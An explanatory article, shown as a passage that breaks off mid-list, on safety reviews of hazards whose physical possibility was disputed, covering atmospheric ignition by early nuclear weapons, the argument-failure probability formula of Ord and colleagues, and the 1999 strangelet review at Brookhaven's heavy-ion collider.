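# Safety reviews of hazards whose physical possibility was disputed

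## What it means to review a hazard that may be impossible

Several times since 1942, scientists have had to judge whether a planned experiment or a new technology could cause a global catastrophe when nobody knew whether the catastrophe was physically possible. Physicists at Los Alamos asked whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Later physicists asked whether a particle collider could make a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks that might convert ordinary matter into strange matter on contact. Other disputes concerned *grey goo*, the imagined result of self-replicating nanomachines consuming the biosphere, and *mirror life*, a hypothetical organism whose molecules would all be mirror images of those found in nature. Each of these fears led to at least one *safety review*, a written assessment for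 decision-makers of whether the activity could cause the feared harm.

In 2008, managers at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, had to decide whether to switch on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a nearly finished ring 27 kilometres around that would smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. The ordinary way to assess a risk is to count past accidents. An insurer who wants to know how often a type of boiler explodes, for example, divides the number of explosions by the years of boiler use. CERN could not do this for the LHC because no one had ever run it, and the accident at issue would have left nobody alive to record it. The five physicists whom CERN asked for a review therefore argued from physics and astronomy. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) found "no basis for any conceivable threat".

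In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the legal scholar Eric Johnson gives three further reasons, beyond the lack of accident records, why standard risk assessment works badly here. First, the people competent to judge a frontier experiment are mostly involved in it; CERN itself boasted that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research. Second, the assessment may depend on knowledge that the experiment is meant to supply. One argument for the LHC's safety relied on Hawking radiation, the predicted evaporation of black holes, which no experiment had confirmed and which the LHC itself might have tested. Third, when the calculated probability of disaster is tiny, the chance of a mistake in the calculation is much larger. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already expressed this last problem as a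 formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2008).

### Four questions in one word

Doubt about whether an outcome can happen at all (*possibility-level uncertainty*) differs from doubt about how often it happens. Even then, the word "possible" runs together four questions:

1. Do the laws of nature allow the outcome?
2. Could anyone build the thing, or trigger the event?
3. Once begun, would it spread or sustain itself?
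4. How bad would it be?

A safety review needs to distinguish hazards that the laws of physics rule out from those that engineers can't build yet, because the second kind may become possible later.

For the bomb and the colliders, the dispute was about natural law. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, but the Los Alamos physicists had to work out whether burning air would produce heat faster than it lost it. Physics alone determines whether such a reaction would spread. With strangelets, too, the doubt was about the start of the chain of events. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) reported that physicists generally found the arguments convincing against the existence of stable strange matter, against its taking the dangerous negatively charged form, and against a collider's producing it. He added that if such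 matter did exist, took that form and was produced, a runaway reaction would be plausible too, and nobody disputed how bad that would be.

Grey goo raised different doubts, mainly about whether self-replicating machines could be built and would spread. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer who had warned of it in 1986, held that runaway replicators were possible under the laws of physics but that no one could build them with existing tools, according to the press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). A week later, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) added that nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering. But many participants at a British workshop thought that self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003).

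The laws of nature almost certainly permit mirror life. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), a group of 38 scientists, wrote that mirror life could function just as well as ordinary life, though the ability to make it was probably at least a decade away. They were uncertain how far mirror bacteria would escape immune systems and predators outside a laboratory, and so how far the bacteria would spread. They were also uncertain how severe the harm would be. They could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, but thought that even a mirror bacterium confined to a few ecosystems could do irreversible harm.

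### Exclusions, bounds and estimates

Kent describes two ways to argue against a feared mechanism. A reviewer can show that it contradicts well-established physics, or that people would already have seen its effects if it were real.

The first kind of answer is a *theoretical exclusion*, an argument that accepted science rules the outcome out. Ellis and his co-authors noted, for example, that under Einstein's general relativity, gravity between fundamental particles is too weak for the LHC to make any black hole. An exclusion is only as reliable as the science behind it, and in some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity does become strong enough to make one.

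The other kind yields an *empirical bound*, an upper limit on a risk inferred from the absence of an expected effect. For colliders, the bounds come from the *cosmic-ray argument*: cosmic rays have long produced collisions like those in a collider, and planets and stars have survived them. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues used this argument in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* to assess the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, near New York. One fear was that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light. About 10<sup>47</sup> comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already happened near enough and long enough ago for such a change to have reached the Earth. The collider would add about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Dividing the second number by the first gives a probability of at most 2 × 10<sup>-36</sup>.

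That figure is a ceiling on the risk. A *risk estimate* is a figure for how likely the outcome actually is, such as the roughly one-in-a-billion annual chance of a large asteroid impact that Ord and colleagues cite. People often confuse the two. A bound of one in a billion is compatible with a true risk of zero, and Kent stresses that if current theory is right, the strangelet risk is exactly zero. He nonetheless advises testing a bound by asking whether one would go ahead if the risk were known to equal it. For this he uses *expected deaths*, the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A bound of 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> on the destruction of a planet with six billion inhabitants allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would license a physics experiment certain to kill 120 people. This seems a fair test of whether a bound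 is enough by itself to justify an experiment. Failing it doesn't show that the experiment is dangerous, and a reviewer who also has good theoretical grounds for ruling out the hazard needn't rely on the bound.

Reviewers often strengthen their case with a *conservative assumption*, one chosen to make the danger look greater than it probably is. For example, published estimates of how common very heavy nuclei are among cosmic rays ranged from one for every 100,000 iron nuclei to ten times that. Jaffe and colleagues used the low figure, which meant fewer natural collisions to count as evidence of safety. But this pessimism has to stop somewhere. They complained that no limit on the risk can be set if a critic may assume "arbitrarily poor physics", and reviewers have to judge which assumptions are that poor.

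Either those who want to proceed or those who want to stop them must also carry the *burden of proof*, the duty to make the case. Adamala and colleagues put it on the builders, arguing that no one should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The *precautionary principle* is a related rule with several versions and many critics. The 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* applies it to environmental harm, stating that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.

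### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a review puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and his co-authors argue that a reader should not simply adopt that number, because it holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Write X for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the safety argument is sound". The reviewer has supplied P(X|A), the probability of X given A. The person deciding needs P(X), and the rules of probability connect the two:

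P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The second half of the sum is the contribution of *argument failure*, the case in which the safety argument is unsound. Now put in some numbers. The argument looks very solid, so say the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand. Catastrophe seems unlikely even if there is a flaw, so call that one in a thousand too. Then

P(X) = (10<sup>-9</sup> × 0.999) + (10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-3</sup>) ≈ 1.001 × 10<sup>-6</sup>

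or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed, rather than that a sound argument had met with one-in-a-billion bad luck.

The same holds when a reviewer declares the outcome impossible, which sets P(X|A) to zero but leaves the second term unchanged. For most everyday risks this doesn't matter, since a small allowance for error might move an estimate from 10% to 10.001%. It matters when the reported probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous, because an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is worth examining, unlike the same extra chance of a house fire.

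The weakest part of the calculation is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. The example merely assumes a value of one in a thousand. If it were one in a trillion, the total would fall back to about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that this quantity is generally the harder one to evaluate. It may sometimes be very small, because a flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger. Jaffe's group made this point about its own cosmic-ray bounds, saying that the strange assumptions that would defeat them would not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. The formula therefore can't establish how risky a collider is, but it does show that a reported 10<sup>-9</sup> can't settle the matter until someone defends a value for P(X|not A). Ord and his co-authors went on to press the LHC's reviewers for such a value.

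#### Where arguments fail

To get a grip on P(not A), they split a safety argument into theory, model and calculation. Someone working out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth takes a *theory* of gravity, Newton's or Einstein's. From it they build a *model*, with positions, speeds and masses, and with decisions about whether to include the other planets. Then they do the *calculation*. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose; Newton's mechanics is strictly wrong and does perfectly well for many jobs. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then

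P(A) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C)

The model's reliability depends on the theory's, while arithmetic can go wrong whatever the physics.

All three have failed in serious work. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory failed because it left out radioactive decay, which supplies extra heat and was unknown at the time. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Johnson recounts that an LHC magnet unit burst during a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, an error that four engineering reviews also missed.

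No one has reliable statistics on how often risk assessments are flawed, so Ord and colleagues borrow figures from other fields. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000, but one statistical model put the rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal faced the scrutiny that the top ones get. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws should be higher. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. They conclude that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk assessors. Small error rates also add up, so an argument with 30 steps, each with a one-in-10,000 chance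 of error, has about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error.

These figures make it hard to believe that any long argument is 99.9999999% certain to be sound. But they are much weaker evidence of how often safety reviews reach the wrong verdict. Most rounding errors don't change anything important, and the paper acknowledges that physics may be less error-prone than medicine.

#### Objections

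Ord and his co-authors accept that a reviewer's error could also mean the real risk is lower than reported. They consider this a good objection to raising the estimate in general, but not when the reported risk is already close to zero. There is almost no room below one in a billion, so practically any value for the risk if the argument fails will raise the total. A reported probability close to 100% would come down for the same reason.

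Another complaint is that this reasoning would forbid everything. No one can prove that dropping a pencil won't somehow destroy the world, and the loss would be enormous if it did. Writers on existential risk call this kind of worry "Pascal's mugging". According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a large enough claimed disaster would seem to prohibit almost anything, however small its probability. *Probing the Improbable* answers that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two expected losses cancel.

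That formula works for pencils, but for the disputed hazards it moves the argument to what counts as a plausible mechanism. Johnson gives a usable standard. He points out that quantum mechanics assigns a minuscule chance to almost any event, so such chances aren't a reason to object to any particular activity, whereas the LHC's critics had a specific route to disaster that began in published theory. Reviewers have something to assess only once somebody has produced such a route. The route may still be a poor one, and the formula doesn't help reviewers judge how good it is.

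Ord and his co-authors also apply the argument to their own work. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reported probabilities at face value, the 10% chance that they are right still raises the one-in-a-billion estimate a hundredfold, to about one in ten million.

They don't think the position is hopeless either, even though some chance of error always remains. Adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both fail, and independent recalculation catches many slips. They also suggest splitting the experts into a team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a team of devil's advocates that tries to demonstrate it, with repeated rounds of mutual criticism. But arguments can be less independent than they seem. Kent warned that the theoretical and empirical cases against strangelets shared some assumptions, so a single mistake about the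 physics might weaken both.

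## Ignition of the atmosphere by nuclear weapons, 1942 to 1946

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a few other physicists met at Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. The bomb would get its energy from *fission*, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Edward Teller, one of the group, was also thinking about *fusion*, the joining of light nuclei, which powers the Sun and needs very high temperatures to start. The group thought a fission bomb might be hot enough to ignite a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller then asked what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can collide and form other nuclei, releasing a lot of energy. If each patch of burning air set off the next, one bomb could burn the whole atmosphere.

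Hans Bethe, who had worked out the main fusion reactions in the Sun, was present. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Bethe described what happened. Oppenheimer "got quite excited", Bethe said, and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory responsible for making plutonium. Meanwhile Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller accepted this very quickly, and Oppenheimer as soon as he returned. Philip Ball, in the magazine Nautilus, quotes a 1982 interview in which Bethe said he had not believed the idea "from the first minute" and would not have made the trip in Oppenheimer's place.

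Compton was still a sensible person to ask, because he had won a Nobel Prize for work on how X-rays scatter off electrons, which matters a great deal to how a fireball cools. He was on holiday by a lake in Michigan at the time. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports from Compton's memoirs that the two men decided they needed further experiments to confirm that the air wouldn't burn. *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* (Wiescher) describes secret wartime work with a particle accelerator at the University of Notre Dame, which supported Compton's estimates of how fast a fireball would radiate its energy away. The risk also depended on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which nobody measured until the 1950s.

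At Los Alamos, which opened in the spring of 1943, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose calculations Bethe considered much better than his own. Teller had therefore both raised the alarm and chosen who would investigate it. Bethe thought Teller deserved praise for giving Konopinski the problem. There is no sign that Teller wanted a particular answer, but nobody outside the project checked the work.

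### What the physicists knew at Trinity

It's easy to come away from popular accounts thinking that Konopinski, Teller and their colleague Cloyd Marvin finished a report on the danger and that Los Alamos then tested its bomb. Ball's article, for instance, goes straight from Bethe's first check to their report, LA-602, without giving its date. The date is 14 August 1946. The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert, took place on 16 July 1945, so the best-known safety review of the atomic bomb came out thirteen months after the test and a year after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. (Ball also has Oppenheimer travelling to Michigan from Los Alamos in July 1943. Bethe, Wiescher and Langanke all put the trip in 1942.)

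Before Trinity, Bethe checked in 1942 whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and Konopinski then studied the question in more detail. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, discussed the question alongside the laboratory's first months in his 1947 technical history. He recorded that at any temperature the energy lost would exceed the energy produced "by a reasonable factor". This is the same argument as in LA-602, at least in outline. It isn't clear how much of the detail in LA-602 had been worked out by July 1945.

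Experts disagree about how settled the question was on the day of the test. Bethe told Horgan that it was "absolutely clear" beforehand that the atmosphere would not ignite. Carr (2021) likewise writes in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, a Los Alamos history of the test, that Bethe and Konopinski demonstrated that it could not. But Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had data on the relevant fusion reactions, and they conclude that the physicists could not yet call ignition impossible. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a motive to make Trinity look worse by comparison, but his letter still suggests that he did not think the earlier risk was zero.

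At the test site, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world. This annoyed General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, though Carr quotes him as deciding afterwards that the talk had eased people's nerves. James Conant, one of the project's senior scientific administrators, was so stunned by the length of the flash that for an instant he thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Bethe was worrying only about whether a component he had helped design would work. That difference seems natural, since Bethe had done the calculations and Conant had to take other people's word for them.

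### How the 1946 argument works

A reaction can travel through the air only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore calculated how fast nitrogen fusion would supply energy at each temperature and how fast energy would escape. If the rate of supply matched the rate of loss at some temperature, that temperature would be an ignition point.

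Fusion releases energy through the fragments of the fused nuclei, which fly off at high speed and transfer energy to whatever they hit. They transfer it most efficiently to other nuclei, which keeps the air hot enough for more fusion. Some of the energy goes to electrons, which radiate it as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy out of the reacting region. This was the main energy loss, and physicists understood it fairly well.

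Konopinski, Marvin and Teller understood the energy gains much less well than the losses, so they explicitly chose to exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure. They treated each nitrogen nucleus as a target of its full physical size and counted every hit as a reaction. In a second version, they allowed for the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which makes slow ones much less likely to fuse. They credited each reaction with 17.7 million electronvolts, the energy released in the most favourable case, and assumed that the fragments would deposit all of it where the reaction occurred.

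"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considers reactions other than those between nitrogen nuclei. Oxygen and the other common constituents of air are more stable than nitrogen and would yield little energy. Hydrogen needed more care, because an explosion over the ocean could throw up clouds of steam, but the paper argues that hydrogen could not add more energy than was already allowed for nitrogen. The fragments of one reaction might also set off another. Some measurements existed for neutrons and alpha particles (helium nuclei) striking nitrogen, and even the highest values were about a sixteenth of the allowance for nitrogen on nitrogen.

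Even with all of these assumptions favoring ignition, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Konopinski and his co-authors called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". They found it disquieting that this ratio shrank as the air got hotter, to a minimum of "only about 1.6", as Wiescher quotes from their abstract.

The margin of 1.6 is the lowest point on a curve based on pessimistic assumptions. It occurs just above a temperature of 10 million electronvolts, or roughly a hundred billion degrees (physicists often state temperatures as energies), which no bomb comes near. Wiescher and Langanke give the temperature of air around a real nuclear explosion as a few million degrees. In air that cool, nuclei move too slowly to overcome their repulsion very often, so fusion is rare. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimated that reaching 10 million electronvolts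 would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, much larger than any then under consideration.

Even then, they concluded that a form of Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air "impossible". X-rays escape from a small fireball, but in a big enough one they hit hot electrons on the way out and, on average, take energy from them, so the fireball loses heat even faster. In keeping with their policy, they left out of the main calculation other effects they knew would reduce the bomb energy available to start the reaction.

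#### The doubts they left in

The abstract of "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) first states that no self-propagating reaction is "likely" to start, but ends by calling a chain reaction in air "impossible". The paper's final page is more cautious, finding it "unreasonable to expect" that the nitrogen reaction could spread. It adds that some less simple way of burning might conceivably sustain itself, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through ground shock and radioactive contamination. The paper calls for more work because the argument is complex and lacks satisfactory experimental foundations.

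These reservations are sensible, and they show the limits of conservative assumptions. If you don't know how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, you can assume that they fuse at every opportunity and see whether the conclusion survives. You can't do that with a way of burning that nobody has thought of, because there is no quantity to overestimate. LA-602 makes a very strong case against the mechanism that Teller proposed, but its only evidence against other mechanisms is that people had looked for them.

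In the early 1950s the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure, among other things, how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. According to Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who took the measurements, nobody told the experimenters directly why they were needed, for security reasons. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion turned out to be less likely than the geometrical assumption of 1946 implied, an assumption chosen to overestimate it. Wiescher, writing alone, says Zucker confirmed Teller's estimates. Both statements can be true if Wiescher means the version that allowed for repulsion. The accelerator began work in 1952, the year the United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device, so the measurements may have come too late to inform that test.

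### Three in a million

The number usually repeated with this story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, about a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the article. Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if it were proved that the chance of vaporizing the Earth was more than "approximately three in one million", and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Later retellings have misstated the number, including Horgan's addendum to the Bethe interview, which gives one in three million, nine times smaller than Buck's figure.

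Buck's sentence makes two claims, one about how much risk Compton would accept and one about how much risk the physicists had found. The second is very hard to believe. Kent writes that he can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, and that LA-602 contains neither a risk estimate nor any result from which someone could derive one. The report's argument supports him, because it compares two rates and finds one always larger, which doesn't yield a probability. Getting one would require estimating how likely the physics or the model was to be wrong, and nobody seems to have tried.

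In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe about Compton's figure through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe answered that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". In the 1970s he had instead blamed Buck, who he thought had completely misunderstood Compton. In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations and so had remained haunted by the fear. These explanations are not entirely consistent, but in all of them the figure has nothing to do with the work at Los Alamos.

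It is also uncertain whether Compton gave the figure at all. Ball notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it because, as far as Kent knows, he never tried to disown the statement, although he could easily have done so and it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. Kent's argument seems stronger, though Compton's silence is weak evidence. If Kent is right, Compton would have regarded a three-in-a-million chance of ending life on Earth as roughly the most the war could justify, but the figure is not evidence of how likely the atmosphere was to ignite. There was no public outcry in 1959. The figure has remained in use, and most recently it inspired a proposed "Compton constant" for AI.

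### The dispute of 1975 and 1976

In November 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, repeated Buck's three-in-a-million figure in "The Ultimate Catastrophe", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Dudley described an accidental chain reaction that would burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans. Bethe replied in the same journal the following year. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities," he wrote; "it is simply impossible." He shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war but saw no need to add a false reason to the many good ones.

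Bethe was right in the sense that air either can or cannot sustain such a reaction, and exploding more bombs does not make ignition more likely. But someone who doesn't yet know which is true can still reasonably ask how confident the experts are, and a probability is one way to answer. Bethe himself had used similar language soon after the war, when, as Time magazine reported, he told the Senate's atomic energy committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". By 1976, "impossible" had better support than it would have had in 1942, thanks to the Oak Ridge measurements and three decades of weapons tests, including a Soviet bomb of 50 megatons (the energy of 50 million tons of TNT) in 1961.

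Dudley accepted some of the criticism and based his argument instead on the ordinary hydrogen in seawater. The *Bulletin*'s editor then closed the correspondence, joking that another reply from Bethe might start a chain reaction "which we could probably not contain". He noted that ordinary hydrogen fuses only at temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun.

The US government had meanwhile asked its other nuclear weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, to look at the article. The director, Roger Batzel, replied in December 1975 with *LLL Comments on "The Ultimate Catastrophe"* (Batzel, 1975). He declined to clear up what he called Dudley's confusion on several points of physics, but concluded, as quoted by Inside Science, that "extremely conservative calculations" had shown that igniting the air or sea was completely impossible, even with bombs of unrealistically high yield.

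Dudley's one worthwhile request was to rerun the calculations on a modern computer. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a new analysis in *Physical Review A*. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances. They also calculated that an ocean could sustain one if it held about twenty times as much deuterium as the Earth's oceans do and something set it off with the energy of 20 million megatons. Those figures convey the danger much better than a safety factor of 1.6 does, because they show how far the real world is from the conditions for disaster.

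Dudley's readers may not have been able to check Bethe's case for themselves. Ball says LA-602 was classified until 1973, but Wiescher and Langanke say 1979. If the later date is right, the fullest account of why the atmosphere was safe was still secret while Bethe was publicly dismissing people who doubted that it was safe.

### Castle Bravo and the reactions nobody counted

Los Alamos also designed the bomb for Castle Bravo, the 1954 test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. With eight more years of experience than it had at the time of LA-602, the laboratory overlooked an important nuclear reaction by leaving lithium-7 out of its model. LA-602 is open to the same kind of error, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's conclusion depends on a complete list of the reactions that matter. Wiescher and Langanke point out that they omitted the reaction in which the bomb's own neutrons turn some nitrogen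 into radioactive carbon-14. This omission had no bearing on ignition, but by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the relative concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

Bravo also exceeded its forecast by a factor of about two to four, which is more than the margin of 1.6, but comparing the two figures can mislead. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield, and a prediction can be too high or too low. The 1946 paper "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" sought an upper limit on the energy that burning air could supply. It allowed every collision to count, and the margin fell to 1.6 only at temperatures thousands of times higher than a bomb produces in air. A missing reaction would have had to release an extraordinary amount of energy to change the conclusion. The lithium mistake also concerned fuel that the designers had chosen and packed together to make it burn,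 whereas ordinary air is thin and loses heat easily.

Castle Bravo is good evidence that P(not A), the chance of a flaw in the argument, was not negligible at Los Alamos. It provides very little evidence about P(X|not A), the chance that the air would have burned if there had been a flaw. Bravo's harm came from fallout. Konopinski and his co-authors had warned that radioactive contamination would remain a danger even if the atmosphere never caught fire, although they were thinking of a far larger release.

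### Who decided, and who could object

In Bethe's account, Teller raised the question with Oppenheimer, who took it to Compton, and Bethe and then Konopinski answered it. All five were working on the bomb. If Buck's report is accurate, Compton alone decided what level of risk was acceptable for everyone on Earth. Taken literally, her sentence also means that he would stop only if someone proved the danger was above his limit, which put the burden of proof on those arguing for caution. A journalist's paraphrase is weak evidence for these conclusions, but there is no competing account of a threshold.

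According to Ball, Compton and Oppenheimer felt that they had to continue because German scientists might be building a bomb, and they would try to quantify the risk as they went. Yet Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. That choice no longer applied by the time of the Trinity test, because Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier, though the war against Japan continued.

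Germany's leaders had a related fear. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might go on without limit, and getting no definite answer. Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the prospect. Germany failed to pursue the bomb because its physicists doubted they could finish one in time, and Ball is clear that the fear of an unlimited reaction was not the reason.

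Groves ordered the American test for 16 July because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether he had a working weapon. On the night, the organisers waited an hour and a half for a storm to pass because rain would have brought concentrated fallout down on the surrounding country. They accepted that the delay meant more people would be awake to see the flash. Those people had no say in the test. The army had evicted ranching families from the land, and nobody told the construction crews what they were building. A press release prepared for the public described an exploding ammunition dump.

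Outsiders could object only once the tests were no longer secret. In 1946 the navy announced that it would explode atomic bombs among ships at Bikini, including one under water, which is far denser than air and rich in hydrogen. In March Percy Bridgman, a physicist who would win the Nobel Prize that year, wrote to Bethe that he worried the sea might ignite. He admitted that nuclear physics wasn't his field, but the reasoning bothered him. To an outsider, he wrote, the case for running even the slightest risk of so colossal a catastrophe "appears exceedingly weak". He also feared that if people later learned how thin the evidence had been, they might turn against science altogether.

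Los Alamos forwarded the letter to Groves, but it isn't clear that anything changed as a result. Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the tests, assured the public that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water, and added that he was not "an atomic playboy". The underwater bomb went off on 25 July 1946. LA-602 is dated twenty days later, and it dealt with air and steam but not the open sea.

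## Strangelets at Brookhaven's heavy-ion collider, 1999 to 2000

In the 1970s, physicists at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory began smashing atomic nuclei together in an accelerator called the Bevalac. Two theorists, Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick, had suggested that squeezed nuclei might turn into a new, very dense form of matter. At a 1974 conference, someone asked what would happen if this matter could grow by absorbing its surroundings. In January 1978 a committee that included Lee spent a day and a half on the question and agreed that the Bevalac couldn't make such matter. One of its reasons was that cosmic rays had been striking the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without destroying it. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, prints the committee's one-page report, which the laboratory director's office couldn't find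 when he asked for a copy.

In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees used cosmic rays to ask whether an accelerator could destroy the vacuum, meaning empty space as we know it. The cosmic-ray argument is therefore at least five years older than the work that usually gets credit for it. According to Jaffe and colleagues, Hut and Rees were responding to a proposal for the machine that became the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven.

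RHIC sent gold nuclei in opposite directions around a ring 3.9 kilometres long and collided them head-on. The aim was to melt their protons and neutrons into a plasma of the quarks and gluons inside them, recreating the state of the universe in its first microsecond. *Scientific American* described the plan in March 1999, and some readers were alarmed. One of them, Walter Wagner, asked whether it was certain that the collider had too little energy to make a small black hole.

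The magazine printed a reply in July from Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize. He dismissed black holes, but went on to mention a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would make strangelets. He compared the resulting worry to ice-nine, the substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes all the water it touches, and then said this disaster wasn't plausible either. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, suggests that the public might never have heard of strangelets otherwise. Later that month *The Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". It quoted a physicist, John Nelson, as saying that a disaster was astonishingly unlikely but that he couldn't prove it. (Kapusta retold this years later in an after-dinner talk on a Danube cruise boat, and Nelson shouted from the far end that the paper had misquoted him.)

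By the time the *Sunday Times* article appeared, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had already appointed a committee of four physicists to report on the danger: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek. Jaffe told a student newspaper that Marburger was in a difficult position, because ignoring an "absurd" safety question would damage the laboratory's reputation, but appointing a panel would make people conclude that the question was serious. Two Harvard physicists, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, called the question "a fair concern".

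The four knew the subject, since Jaffe had co-written one of the main papers on strange matter. But the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner objected that each of them either planned to work on RHIC or wanted its results for his own theories. Kapusta replied that, as far as he knew, the two experimentalists had never worked in the same collaboration and the two theorists had never written a paper together. He added that physicists enjoy attacking one another's work. This is a reason to expect the four to catch each other's mistakes, but it doesn't answer Posner's complaint that they all wanted the machine to run.

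### What the review covered

The committee considered black holes, vacuum decay and strangelets. It first addressed a common misunderstanding by explaining that exotic effects depend on how tightly energy is packed, not the total amount. A gold collision at RHIC had more total energy than any earlier accelerator collision, but far less than a baseball bat hitting a fastball.

For black holes, the four reviewers imagined all the energy of a collision squeezed into the smallest volume they could justify. Gravity there would still have been too weak to form a black hole by a factor of about 10<sup>22</sup>. This argument ruled out black holes on theoretical grounds, and it assumed that gravity behaves at tiny distances as Einstein's theory predicts.

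Theory was less help with vacuum decay, the feared change of empty space to a lower-energy state, so the committee relied on Hut and Rees's count of natural collisions. The resulting limit of 2 × 10<sup>-36</sup> is for iron nuclei. Gold is much rarer in cosmic rays, so counting only gold weakens the limit to 2 × 10<sup>-26</sup>.

Strangelets took up most of the report. Kent lists five things that would all have to be true for one to destroy the Earth:

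1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Strangelets can be stable with a negative electric charge.
3. Collisions between gold nuclei at RHIC can produce negatively charged strangelets that last long enough to matter.
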